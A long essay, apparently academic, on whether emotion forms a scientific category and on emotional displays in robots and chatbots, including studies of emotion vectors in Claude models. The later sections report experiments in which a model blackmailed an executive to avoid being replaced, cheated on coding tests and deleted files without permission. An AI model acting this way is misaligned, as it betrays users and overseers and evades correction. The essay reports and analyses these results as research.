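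A defender of the proposal can object that adding up features ignores its causal part. Zoologists decide whether the three-legged animal is a tiger by looking at what produced its features, not by counting them. To classify emotions this way, researchers would need to know which process keeps the features together. Scherer's candidate is appraisal. But if appraisal decides the hard cases, the other features are only symptoms, and the definition is again an appraisal criterion, with the same difficulty over the typing error. If any mutual influence among the components is enough, the runner on the hill counts as having an emotion. Researchers have also measured only weak coherence among the components, so it is uncertain whether any one process holds them together.

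Scherer draws on Hibberd, a theorist of scientific definition, who holds that all instances of a real kind share something identical. Scherer could say that the five components meet this requirement because people always have some degree of each, but the components would then also be present in every episode that is not an emotion.

Allowing subtypes creates a further problem. If terror and quiet regret depend on different processes, "emotion" may be a name like "jade", which covers two minerals whose formation has to be studied separately.

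### Water, air and emotion

Moors thinks emotion researchers are in this position. In *Theory Development and Concepts* (2022), Moors calls the four-step path from a working definition to a scientific one the demarcation–explanation cycle. The second step, explanation, can specify what something consists of, what causes it, or both.

Water completed the cycle, but air, which Aristotle had counted among the basic materials, did not. Each of the gases in air became the topic of a new cycle.

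*Demarcation-Explanation Cycle Applied to Emotion Theories* (Moors, 2022) lists the features that working definitions of emotion usually mention. According to these definitions, important events cause emotions, which have both mental and bodily aspects. They also describe emotions as intense, pleasant or unpleasant, automatic, hard to set aside and apparently irrational. If emotion is a category like water, a common structure or cause should underlie these features and be found only in emotions. Moors considers the main candidates and rejects each one.

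| Proposed mark of emotion | Moors's objection |
|---|---|
| The five components and the causal links among them | Losing the soap in the shower produces them too |
| An affect program | The evidence for such programs is weak or absent |
| High relevance, control precedence and synchronization | All three come in degrees, and no special mechanism handles the high end |
| The person's classification of the experience as an emotion | The same mechanism also produces classifications that have nothing to do with emotion |

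Her two standards for a scientific definition come from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The definition should overlap reasonably well with the everyday idea, and findings about some members of the category should extend to the rest. She thinks a definition based on high relevance meets only the first standard.

The third objection in the table is the most open to challenge because it depends on Moors's own theory that goal-directed processes produce most behaviour. An experiment could raise the stakes gradually and check whether people still adjust their behaviour when its outcome loses value. If they stopped adjusting once the stakes passed some level, a different mechanism would have taken over, and high relevance would mark a real boundary. Moors says that the absence of such a switch should convince theorists who define emotional urges by their relevance, but she accepts that her proposal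 still needs thorough testing.

Her comparison with air is also less apt than it looks. Nitrogen and oxygen mix in air without bonding, whereas Moors believes that the components of an emotional episode strongly affect one another. She denies that these effects are special to emotion. On her view, emotion is more like hot water, which differs from cold water in temperature but is not a separate chemical kind. People still have good reason to distinguish the two, because hot water can scald them.

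Philosophers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries debated whether emotions were more like chemical compounds or physical aggregates, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Thomas Dixon responds to psychologist Agnes Moors on emotions*. Moors treats them as compounds, but of a kind that also occurs without emotion.

### Russell's looser components

Air is a better comparison for Russell's theory of psychological construction. In Moors's account of the theory, the components may affect one another, but only weakly, because the situation also acts on each of them directly. For example, a man whose dog runs into the road sprints after it, which speeds up his heart, and shouts because the dog may come when he calls. He also feels bad and agitated. These components occur together largely because the dog in the road gives him several things to do at once.

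Russell uses the term "core affect" for the raw feeling of being well or unwell, stirred up or calm. A person may also classify their state as fear. Russell calls the resulting experience an emotional meta-experience, and does not think a fear mechanism has to produce it.

Moors cites two experiments as support for this part of the theory. In one, people who had repeated an emotion word 30 times became worse at recognising that emotion in faces than people who had repeated it three times. This shows that words affect how people read others' faces, but it doesn't show that they shape a person's own fear. The other experiment is more relevant to people's own emotions. Participants concentrated on either an angry or a frightened person in a picture, and the two groups later differed in how much risk they took, as if they had interpreted their own feelings as anger or fear. This evidence is still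 indirect, because the picture might have changed how dangerous the risks seemed without changing how participants classified their feelings.

Appraisal theorists reply that a situation affects most components through the person's evaluation of it. The man sprints and shouts because he sees that his dog is in danger, and he would do neither if the dog belonged on the other side of the road. Moors agrees with appraisal theorists about how strong the links are, but agrees with Russell about the status of the category.

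| Theory | Causal links among components | Do emotional episodes form a scientific category? |
|---|---|---|
| Scherer's appraisal theory | Strong | Yes |
| Russell's psychological construction | Weak | No |
| Moors's goal-directed theory | Strong | No |

Evidence of strong links among the components would therefore count against Russell's account of them, but it would not show that emotion is a scientific category.

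### Who decides what is emotional?

Both sceptics set out to explain emotional episodes instead of emotions, and Moors uses laypeople's judgement to identify those episodes. This is reasonable as a first step, since chemists also began with whatever people called water. But it makes the topic depend on which people researchers ask. Scherer notes that languages differ in how many emotion terms they have and how finely they divide the domain, so speakers of different languages might identify different sets of episodes.

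Starting from the episodes that laypeople choose also limits what the argument can prove. If those episodes have no common mechanism, the everyday category fails, but a revised one might succeed, as "fish" did once whales were excluded. Carnap's first standard allows such changes because it requires only a fair overlap with the original idea. To rule out a useful category, Moors would have to consider similar sets of episodes as well as the everyday one.

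### Barrett's populations

Barrett (2017), in *Categories and Their Role in the Science of Emotion*, agrees that emotions have no common essence, but considers the contrast between "emotions" and "emotional episodes" a false dichotomy. She distinguishes two mistakes about categories. The first is to assume that a hidden mechanism makes each member what it is. The second is to assume that the members share a pattern, like a fingerprint, or that there is one best example. Scherer's cluster avoids the second mistake because its members can differ in any feature, but appraisal still looks like a hidden mechanism.

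Barrett treats an emotion category as a population of varied instances. Happiness can be pleasant and exciting, as when someone finishes a hard task to applause, or pleasant and calm, as after a good night's sleep. It can also be unpleasant, as when someone has good news and cannot reach the friend they want to tell. Different brain processes may produce the same kind of instance. In her view, scientists stipulate definitions of emotion to suit their purposes rather than discover them, so asking what is and is not an emotion is no longer meaningful.

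But Barrett's own theory seems to answer that question, since it makes the use of emotion concepts the criterion. That criterion requires a way to tell which concepts are emotion concepts. If people simply stipulate that dread is one and hunger is not, they have also stipulated the boundary of emotion.

Moors accepts that emotional behaviour varies with context but wants to explain the variation. People run away from a tiger. The loud noise of their train entering the station may also be threatening, but they run towards the train so they don't miss it. Moors explains the difference by the value of each action in its setting. Her explanation covers what people do, but it doesn't determine which of the two reactions is emotional. Neither she nor Barrett thinks science needs to answer that question.

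### Emotions as social facts

In *Embodiment, Context-Sensitivity, and Discrete Emotions*, Eickers, Loaiza and Prinz defend the category against Moors. According to Moors, they object that her theory neglects the body. She answers that bodily activity is organised around actions, so the body prepares the legs for running in much the same way whether the runner is frightened or out jogging.

Defenders of the category also cite evidence that emotions can affect behaviour differently even when both are unpleasant. Moors discusses one study in which people made to feel afraid acted less generously than people made to feel guilty, and another in which anger led to more risk-taking than disgust. She replies that the procedures may have changed how people appraised the situation or what they expected to gain. Fear and guilt would then be rough names for the real causes. She may be right, but rough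 names can still support useful predictions, and supporting her reply would require studies that separate the emotion from the appraisals that usually come with it.

They also argue that emotions are real in people's experience and social lives. Someone who believes she is angry may act accordingly, and others then respond to her anger. Moors takes this to suggest that emotions could share a consequence even if they share no cause, but she objects that only the belief that one is angry has been shown to have effects. If a man jumps out of a window because he believes he has supernatural powers, his belief explains the jump even though he has no such powers.

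The comparison is unfair in one respect, because believing that one is angry may help to make one angry, while believing in supernatural powers does not create any. Moors describes how a woman who thinks of her shouting as anger may expect others to excuse it, which makes her more likely to shout. In this respect anger is more like money, since banknotes need no common physical structure to be money, only people's shared treatment of them. The analogy supports a category for social science, but it does not provide the common mechanism that Moors requires.

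In *Why goal-directed cycles still explain most phenomena called emotions* (2026), Moors responds to several commentators, including Prinz, who still resist her conclusion that science should drop the category of emotion.

### Boundaries within the components

Researchers who drop the category of emotion, as the sceptics propose, no longer have to decide where emotion ends, but they still have to decide where each component ends. Some of these boundaries are easier to test. Moors distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from habit by whether the behaviour changes when the value of its outcome changes. A man who keeps opening the biscuit tin after biscuits have begun to make him sick is probably acting from habit. There is no comparable test for whether his disappointment at finding the tin empty is strong enough to be an emotion.

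Feeling is harder to delimit. Moors suggests that a mental representation must reach one level of quality to influence unconscious processes and a higher level to become conscious. Attention, duration and stimulus intensity can all raise its quality. Her proposal requires two boundaries instead of one, and she knows of no tool for studying what an experience is like separately from what it is about. The boundary of appraisal may even disappear, since she considers extending the term to cover information processing in general.

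Some practical questions still concern the whole episode. A psychiatrist deciding whether a widow's grief has become an illness can measure her sleep, thoughts and withdrawal separately, but to interpret the results, the psychiatrist also needs to know how these usually develop together after a death. "Grief" can be a useful category for that purpose even if "emotion" is not.

The sceptical view changes the account of expression most, because the word "expression" implies an emotion to express. Moors treats facial expressions as serving goals, like any other behaviour. A person may frown at a colleague instead of attacking because a frown can persuade the colleague with fewer bad consequences. Researchers can study what led to the frown and what it achieved without deciding whether it expressed anger.

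## Emotional expression without an underlying emotion

A frown can help someone get their way even when they aren't angry, and people can be angry without frowning. Robots and chatbots now also produce frowns, smiles and sympathetic words, and it is unclear what, if anything, these express.

### Displaying, expressing and reporting

A person displays an emotion when they produce its usual signs, such as a raised voice. They express the emotion, in the strict sense, when they produce those signs because they have the emotion. They report the emotion when they say that they have it, which they can do in a flat voice.

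Displaying an emotion is not sufficient for having it. A bored shop assistant who smiles at a customer, for example, displays joy without having any. Smith and Abell, in the *Introduction* to the collection *The Expression of Emotion*, call such a smile "expressive of" joy but not an expression of it. An actor playing Creon in *Antigone* may sob every night over Creon's dead son. *Looking angry and sounding sad* suggests that the actor is expressing Creon's grief and not his own. Some actors make themselves sad to cry convincingly, but the performance doesn't depend on it.

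Expression isn't necessary for an emotion either. A woman whose manager takes the credit for her work may be furious and bite her tongue. Smith and Abell use tongue-biting to make a further point, that anger can cause behaviour that doesn't express it.

The same words can express an emotion or merely report it. Bar-On gives the example of "I am feeling sad" in *Expression and Meaning*. One person says it as the sadness comes over them, and another says it because a therapist has convinced them it is true.

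According to *Expressing, Showing and Representing* (2016), a person can express their own state of mind only if they are in that state. Other philosophers, such as Nelson Goodman, allow insincere expressions. The dispute is mostly about the word "express", since both sides agree that a shop assistant can smile without being joyful. But the word matters for machines, because in the strict sense "the robot expressed fear" implies that the robot was afraid, so "display" is the safer term.

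As Smith and Abell explain, the psychologist Alan Fridlund thinks that even in people, an angry face is not typically caused by anger and serves as a threat. This is close to Frijda's view of expression as a way of dealing with an event. If Fridlund is right, an emotional expression without an underlying emotion is not unusual. But a threat normally communicates an intention to attack, so we could still ask whether a robot with an angry face has such an intention.

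### What lies between input and display

Engineers can make a robot look sad in at least three ways. They can write a script that makes a toy dog whimper when nobody has touched it for ten minutes. They can add a classifier that estimates the user's mood from their face or voice, and have the robot lower its head when the user seems unhappy. Or they can give the robot an internal variable that tracks how things are going for it and affects its other behaviour as well as its face.

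| Design | What the sad face depends on | What is left if the face stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Script | A fixed rule | The rule |
| Mood classifier | An estimate of the user's mood | The estimate |
| Internal variable | A state of the robot | The state and its effects on other behaviour |

The robot Kismet has the third design. Breazeal (2003), in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, describes it as a mechanical head, half as large again as an adult's, with movable eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears. It has three "drives": to engage with people, to engage with toys and to rest. When someone shakes a toy too close to its face, the following happens:

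1. The vision system combines the toy's size, speed and distance, and classes it as threatening. A gentler toy would count as desired if the drive for toys were active, and as undesired if the drive for people were.
2. The program tags the threat with three numbers, each on a scale from −1250 to 1250. These are 1200 for arousal, −1000 for valence (very unfavourable) and −1000 for stance (strong avoidance).
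3. Separate processes for fear, anger, joy and other emotions compare these numbers with their own profiles. The activation of each process is its fit with the numbers, plus a constant, plus a bonus for already being active, minus a decay term. The most active process wins.
4. If fear wins and passes a threshold, Kismet's face, voice and posture change. If it passes a second, higher threshold, Kismet closes its eyes and turns its head away.

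Kismet also has a classifier for tone of voice, but the result affects the face only indirectly. The program treats a soothing tone as soothing only if Kismet is already in a distressed state, and as neutral speech otherwise.

Breazeal puts "emotion" in quotation marks when drawing an analogy with animals. Kismet's "emotional" reaction consists of an event, an appraisal, an expression and an action tendency. It does not include feeling, and its closest equivalent to bodily change is the arousal number, which Breazeal says corresponds "very roughly" to activity in the autonomic nervous system.

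The companion chatbot Replika works differently. Its affectionate replies come from a language model, a program that generates text based on patterns it has learned from a large amount of other text. Users name their Replika, design its avatar and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and it remembers earlier conversations. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Replika had over 30 million users by August 2024.

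Developers usually train such models further to make them sound warm. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, in which people compare pairs of replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The model learns which comforting phrases people rate highly, but not whether those phrases comforted anyone.

A chatbot like this is hard to place in the table. It can say "I missed you" without anyone having written that line or programmed a variable for missing someone. But training can produce representations that no engineer planned, including representations of emotions, so the lack of a designed variable doesn't show that the chatbot has no internal representation of missing someone.

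*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025; funded by the AI company Inflection AI) distinguishes between detecting signs of distress in what a user writes, updating internal representations that play the role of an appraisal, and producing words that people find reassuring. A chatbot could detect distress and respond kindly without representing anything as good or bad for itself.

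### Why an internal variable makes a difference

The toy dog has no state that its whimper could express, only a rule about ten minutes. The mood classifier adds a state, but that state is an estimate of how the user feels. If the robot lowers its head because the user looks unhappy, it has registered the user's unhappiness, not its own.

Kismet has an internal state, its fear process, that does more than move its face. If its facial motors failed, this process could still make it turn away, much as the furious woman is still angry while biting her tongue. An engineer could also make Kismet grimace by operating the motors directly while the fear process was inactive, and the grimace would then be like the shop assistant's smile. So we can ask whether a particular grimace came from the state that normally produces it. We can't ask this about the toy dog, because it has no such state.

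However, a state of this kind is not enough for emotion. Suppose a heating system uses the same temperature reading to switch on the boiler and to show a frown on a screen when the room is cold. The reading would still switch on the boiler if the screen broke, but nobody would call the reading displeasure. Kismet's programmers named one of its processes "fear", but the name doesn't make the process fear, since the robot would behave the same way if they had named it "process 7". On the strict view of expression, Kismet's grimace expresses fear only if that process is fear, and whether it is depends on what an emotion requires.

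### What users believe

People can recognise what a display is meant to show without believing that there is an emotion behind it. Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026), in *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, showed 100 people ten short clips of Reachy Mini, a small robot with few moving parts and no humanlike face. Viewers named the intended emotion with modest accuracy overall, and recognised anger, sadness and interest more easily than love, shame or disgust. They also rated the robot as warmer when its expression was positive. These results don't show that viewers thought the robot felt anything, since people can also recognise a puppet's expression as sad.

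*The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025) comes closer to measuring belief. About 34 people, split into two groups, talked to the humanoid robot NAO, which made emotional remarks such as "I've felt frustrated" to only one group. That group rated the robot's emotional reactivity much higher, at 29.1 against 22.3, but this scale includes items about the robot's response to the user, such as "NAO adapted to how I felt". When participants rated the robot's own emotional states, the averages were 20 and 19.3. The paper reports this difference as significant (p = 0.048), but its test statistic of 1.16 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.25. The study is therefore good evidence that people found the robot responsive, but hardly any that they thought it had more emotions.

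Most people seem to attribute little emotion to language models. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 470 American adults without expertise in AI rated, on a seven-point scale, how much these models have each of 40 mental capacities. Some participants first watched a five-minute video that presented the models as machines, tools or companions, and the rest watched no video.

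| Type of capacity | After the companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the emotional ratings by about half a point, but they stayed near the bottom of the scale. The researchers found the effect again nine months later with 604 people. However, "emotional" was an informal label for capacities whose ratings tended to correlate. The second study used five of them, free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, and someone could attribute all five to a chatbot without thinking it had ever been sad.

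Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 users of the companion chatbot Replika and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom used their chatbot for more than three hours a week. They defined sentience as the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Of the Replika users, 27.7% believed that some AI is already sentient, compared with 8.9% of the ChatGPT users. Replika users were also more inclined to see minds or spirits in machines generally, which may be why they chose a companion chatbot, so the survey doesn't show that Replika's displays of emotion changed their minds.

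Interviews suggest that many users don't have a settled view. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), Chen, Xue and colleagues interviewed 52 people in China who had an emotional connection with a chatbot, 35 of whom described it as a romantic partner. Twenty-one spoke of the AI as having a consciousness of its own, and 14 acknowledged that it was a program running on data. Four felt responsible for responding to its moods, for instance by comforting it. The researchers think users often suspend disbelief, putting their emotional experience ahead of what they know. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants called chatbot empathy "programmed", but one added that "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" in it because that is more comforting.

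### Do the displays deceive?

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist who studies how people relate to technology, is a prominent critic of emotional machines. According to Li and colleagues, she warns that these machines offer "companionship without friendship" and may lead people to forget the value of real human contact. Other critics say more directly that the machines' displays of emotion are deceptive.

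*Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015) identifies three assumptions behind the charge of deception: that the robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. The first is the easiest to give up. A toy dog has no intentions, and its designers may have wanted only to entertain, but Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that there is deception in social robotics even if nobody intended it. This is plausible, since a harmless snake with the markings of a venomous one deceives predators without intending to.

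The assumption about pretending also matters less than it seems to. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that people rarely mistake a robot for a human or an animal, except perhaps briefly. But a visitor who knows that Kismet is a robot may still believe that it was frightened.

Defenders reply that users aren't fooled by these displays. The ratings from the general public support this, but more than a quarter of the Replika users, who see the most of these displays, thought that some AI already has feelings. The reply works better for someone who knowingly plays along, like a reader who cries over a novel. Even then, a chatbot that looks hurt when its user wants to leave may keep the user talking without changing what they believe. That would be a reason to object to the display as manipulation rather than deception.

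Another reply is that the displays make no false claim. Fischer, in *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors*, points out that much human emotional expression is also conventional, and argues that robots need such signals to work with people over the long term. A shop assistant's smile misleads few customers, because they know it is customary, and the same could become true of a robot that smiles when it hands over a tool. The reply is weaker for a chatbot that writes "I missed you", because that sentence, unlike a smile, states something that can be false. Someone who has chosen the chatbot as a romantic partner has good reason to take it literally, though perhaps users will come to read it as they read "yours sincerely" at the end of a letter.

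Whether a display misleads depends on what people come to believe, while whether there is an emotion depends on what is going on in the person or machine. An actor's sobs mislead nobody, even though the actor isn't grieving. A passenger who hides terror behind a calm face misleads the child in the next seat, even though the fear is real. A chatbot could also mislead people by denying that it has feelings, if it had them. The Replika users who think that some AI is sentient may well be wrong, but the survey measured only their beliefs, so it can't show that they are. If the museum put up a sign next to Kismet saying that it has no feelings, fewer visitors would be misled, but the fear process would be the same.

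## Which components language models have

Researchers have to examine a language model's internal activity to find out whether anything lies behind a statement like "I missed you". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They found internal representations of emotion concepts that influence the model's behaviour, and concluded that it has "functional emotions", their term for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and that depend on these representations.

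### Finding the emotion vectors

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and a pattern in these numbers can represent a concept. The researchers looked for patterns that represent emotions in five steps:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions and related states, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "sluggish".
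2. For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, which made 205,200 stories in all. The instructions forbade the word itself and its direct synonyms, so a story had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue, bodily sensations and the like.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
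4. They averaged these results for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The remainder was that emotion's vector.
5. They removed from each vector the main patterns found in emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to explain half of the variation in those dialogues.

For example, suppose the model had only two activations, which average 5 and 3 in stories about fear and 5 and 1 in all the stories. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the fear vector, (0, 2). Only the second activation distinguishes fear, so a new text activates the fear vector more strongly when its second activation is larger.

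The researchers then tested the vectors on 12 prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, measuring activations just before the model began its reply. A prompt from a user who had received an eviction notice activated "desperate", for example, and one from a user whose dog had died activated "sad". All 12 prompts also activated "loving", perhaps because the model was about to give a caring reply.

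In another test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active in the model's later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The user sounds equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector was responding to the danger rather than the tone.

### Steering the model's choices

A vector might track emotional content without affecting anything else. The researchers tested for effects by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model processes text and observing what changes.

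They first measured the model's preferences among 64 activities by pairing each activity with every other in both orders (4,032 pairs) and recording which one the model favoured. From these choices they calculated an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The model tended to prefer activities whose descriptions activated "blissful" (r = 0.71) and to avoid those that activated "hostile" (r = −0.74).

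The researchers then steered the model while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised these activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, an activity previously chosen half the time against some alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering correlated strongly with how well each vector had predicted preferences beforehand (r = 0.85).

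These results show that the vectors affect the model's stated choices, but the scores alone don't show how. Adding the "hostile" vector to the description of a data-formatting task might make the model less favourable to the same task, or it might make the task itself seem to involve hostility.

Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one experiment, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's email assistant and learned that an executive who was having an affair was about to have it replaced. It blackmailed him 22% of the time without steering, 72% with a little "desperate" added, and never with "calm" added. In another experiment, the model had to write code to pass tests that it could not pass honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed "desperate" and about 70% when they boosted it.

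### No lasting state and no claim about feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues say that none of this implies that the model has subjective experience. They also found no sign that the model's activity holds a persistent emotional state for the Assistant, the character it plays when it talks to users. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. If the model writes a story about a frightened child, the fear vector tracks the child's fear. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the Assistant and any fictional character.

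To look for a lasting state, the researchers trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or had no occasion to express them. It identified the right one of 15 emotions between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran the classifier on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

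A model can behave consistently without a lasting emotional state because its attention mechanism retrieves information from earlier tokens. Someone with no memory could likewise keep up a quarrel by letter if they reread all the letters before writing each sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that people's emotions usually persist, but suggest that it may be wrong to expect persistence from a system built this way. They also can't rule out a lasting state that their methods missed.

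### The five components

The evidence for something like appraisal is fairly good. In the Tylenol example, the model's later layers combined a number with its context and represented the result as dangerous. However, appraisal concerns one's own goals, and the overdose threatens the user. A better example is a long coding session in which the "desperate" vector became active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. In one coding test, the same vector rose as attempts failed and fell when a cheating solution passed. These events affect a goal the model is pursuing, although a user set the goal and it is unclear whether the model has anything to lose. The researchers also looked for emotions rather than the separate judgements of relevance, control and blame that appraisal theorists think give rise to them.

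Language models lack bodily change, as Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge. Their list of words includes "sleepy", "tired" and "worn out", and they say the same method could find vectors for many other concepts. A vector for tiredness doesn't make a model tired, so a vector for fear can't be enough to make it afraid. Any argument that a model has an emotion therefore has to rest on what the vector does.

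The steering results are the main evidence for action tendencies. Steering toward "desperate" led to blackmail in one setting and cheating in another, which resembles Frijda's idea of a readiness not tied to one action. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone does not explain the effect. Moderate steering toward "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

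Angry and desperate people also behave this way in stories, so a model trained on human writing may simply be using the concept of desperation to write a desperate character. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that the model does its work by playing a character, so whatever shapes the character also shapes real emails and code. They are right about the consequences, but a readiness in Frijda's sense should also have control precedence. To show that, an experimenter would have to check whether the tendency interrupts an unrelated task and resumes after a distraction.

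In language models, expression can vary separately from behaviour. When the researchers suppressed "calm", the model cheated more and wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that boosting "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning seemed composed and methodical. Those cases resemble the terrified passenger with the calm face, except that an experimenter induced the "desperation".

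The study provides no direct evidence about feeling. In a later report on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the emotion vectors with the emotions the model expressed when asked about its own circumstances, and found correlations from 0.18 to 0.46. A model's words and vectors could agree perfectly even if the model experienced nothing, and Anthropic says it does not treat the vectors as evidence for or against experience.

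### Do the vectors reorganise anything?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the term "functional emotions" without requiring a body, a face or feelings. They argue that the two core functions of emotions are to interpret situations in a context-sensitive way and to reorganise processing across several systems in response. When people become afraid, their attention narrows to the threat, they decide faster, they remember different things and their motivation shifts. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes as part of the fear, and think that Claude's vectors only change its output.

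They grant that Claude interprets situations flexibly, but find it suspicious that each emotion has a consistent vector. Brain imaging has not shown a consistent pattern for each human emotion, and the same emotion can involve different activity in different people and situations. They conclude that the researchers probably found the meanings of emotion words rather than emotional states.

This part of the objection is weaker than it looks, because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories. Averaging keeps what the stories have in common and hides their differences, so the vectors can't show that every instance of "afraid" in the model is alike. Even if the instances were alike, it is not obvious why being more consistent than a brain should disqualify a system. However, Sofroniew and colleagues themselves describe the vectors as representations of emotion concepts. The main disagreement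 is over whether the effects of those representations justify calling them functional emotions.

On the second function, Goldenberg and Gross note that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, and say that attention does not narrow and no pathway speeds up. But most of a person's brain anatomy also stays fixed during a fright. In a language model, the activations determine which earlier tokens the attention mechanism draws on, so adding a vector in one layer could change which tokens later layers draw on. Sofroniew and colleagues don't report whether the "afraid" vector concentrates the model's attention on threats, and nobody has yet shown whether the vectors reorganise attention.

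Goldenberg and Gross could argue that the preference experiment doesn't demonstrate a change in motivation, only that the model became more likely to produce one letter than another. They ask for more than "a shift in the probability of the next token".

### Agents that work in many steps

A small shift can have a larger effect than that phrase suggests when a model works as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal. Suppose a vector raises the chance of starting to cheat at each step from 1% to 5%. Over 20 steps, the chance of cheating at some point rises from 18% to 64%. But a large cumulative effect doesn't require reorganisation, since a slightly loaded die also produces very different totals after many throws without anything inside it being reorganised. Answering the objection therefore requires showing that the agent's way of working changes and that the change lasts.

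The steering in the blackmail experiment can't show that the state lasts, because the researchers added the vector throughout. The report on Mythos Preview describes cases without steering. In one, a tool the model needed returned no output over 847 attempts. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose near the end as the model drafted its apology. In another kind of case, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing, the model repeatedly writes a different word from the one it is trying to give. Across 40 examples, "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose at the first wrong word, stayed high until the model recovered, then returned to normal.

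Goldenberg and Gross say that emotions last longer than reflexes, are more bounded than moods, and fade as the situation resolves. These episodes fit that description, but each failure also added text about failing, which could have activated the vectors again. A man trying to open a jammed lock also has a new reason for frustration every time he turns the key, but we would expect him to be irritable with someone who asked him an unrelated question.

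An experimenter could give the model an unrelated task halfway through and check whether the vectors stay active and affect how it does the task. Sofroniew and colleagues ran a somewhat similar experiment, in which a user says that a marriage has been going really well or has been really hard, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" vector remained somewhat less active during the party description when the marriage had been hard. But a troubled marriage is relevant to planning an anniversary party, so the experiment didn't test whether the vectors persist when the subject changes.

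There is better evidence of a change in how the model reaches decisions. Anthropic took coding sessions in which Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and reran them from just before the action. The model was less likely to go ahead if it deliberated first, and the internal representations that mattered most were those that encouraged or suppressed this deliberation. Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, and those for negative emotions made them less likely. If the vectors worked by changing how much the model deliberated, their effect would be close to the change in decision-making that Goldenberg and Gross mean.

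But vectors for character traits such as rigour, which is not an emotion, also made destructive actions less likely. This supports the claim that emotion representations influence the model in the same way as any other feature of the context. To answer that claim, researchers would need to find an effect that emotion vectors have on attention, deliberation and motivation together and that other vectors do not have. So far, they have found lasting activation in some cases and effects on decisions in others, but have not shown one producing the other in a single episode.

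### Causal use and affective role

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) describes what is missing more precisely. It takes four conditions that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for deciding whether a language model represents beliefs, and applies them to emotion.

| Condition | What it requires of a belief representation | Zare's assessment for emotion |
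|---|---|---|
| Use | It affects the output in the way a belief should | Causal influence shown, full emotional role not shown |
| Coherence | It is consistent, for instance when a sentence is reworded | Partly supported |
| Uniformity | One method of reading it works across subjects | Not established |
| Accuracy | It is reliably correct | No direct equivalent |

Fear is not true or false, so it has no equivalent of accuracy. The closest measure is whether the fear is appropriate, and judging that requires a standard for what a situation calls for.

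The most important distinction here is the one in the first row, between having effects and having a full affective role. Steering shows that the vectors have effects, but a representation of almost any concept could affect what a model writes. Zare requires coordinated changes in appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act for a full affective role. This requirement is close to Goldenberg and Gross's second function, but Zare is more willing to grant that current models have a limited form of "functional emotional organization".

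Zare also asks whose emotion it is. Human writing already contains the relations among fear, anger and shame, so a model could learn them without having any emotions of its own. Evidence of its own emotions would have to reflect what happens to the system itself. The 847 failed attempts look promising because they happened to Mythos Preview, not to a character in a story. But the "desperate" vector might have behaved the same way if the model had only processed a record of another model's failures. Comparing the two cases would be a fairly simple experiment, and a difference would be evidence that the model has a stake in the outcome.

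Zare thinks that for emotions with real stakes, a system needs internal conditions that affect its ability to keep functioning, whatever is written in its text. An empty battery stops a robot even if the robot ignores the words "low battery". A token budget is a borderline case. An enforced limit stops the work when the tokens run out, even if the model has written that plenty remain, but the end of a session need not damage the model, which can start another one. Zare also doubts that giving a model a log of past conversations is enough for resentment or gratitude to build up. The log would have to change how the model evaluates later events, not merely give it more text to consult.

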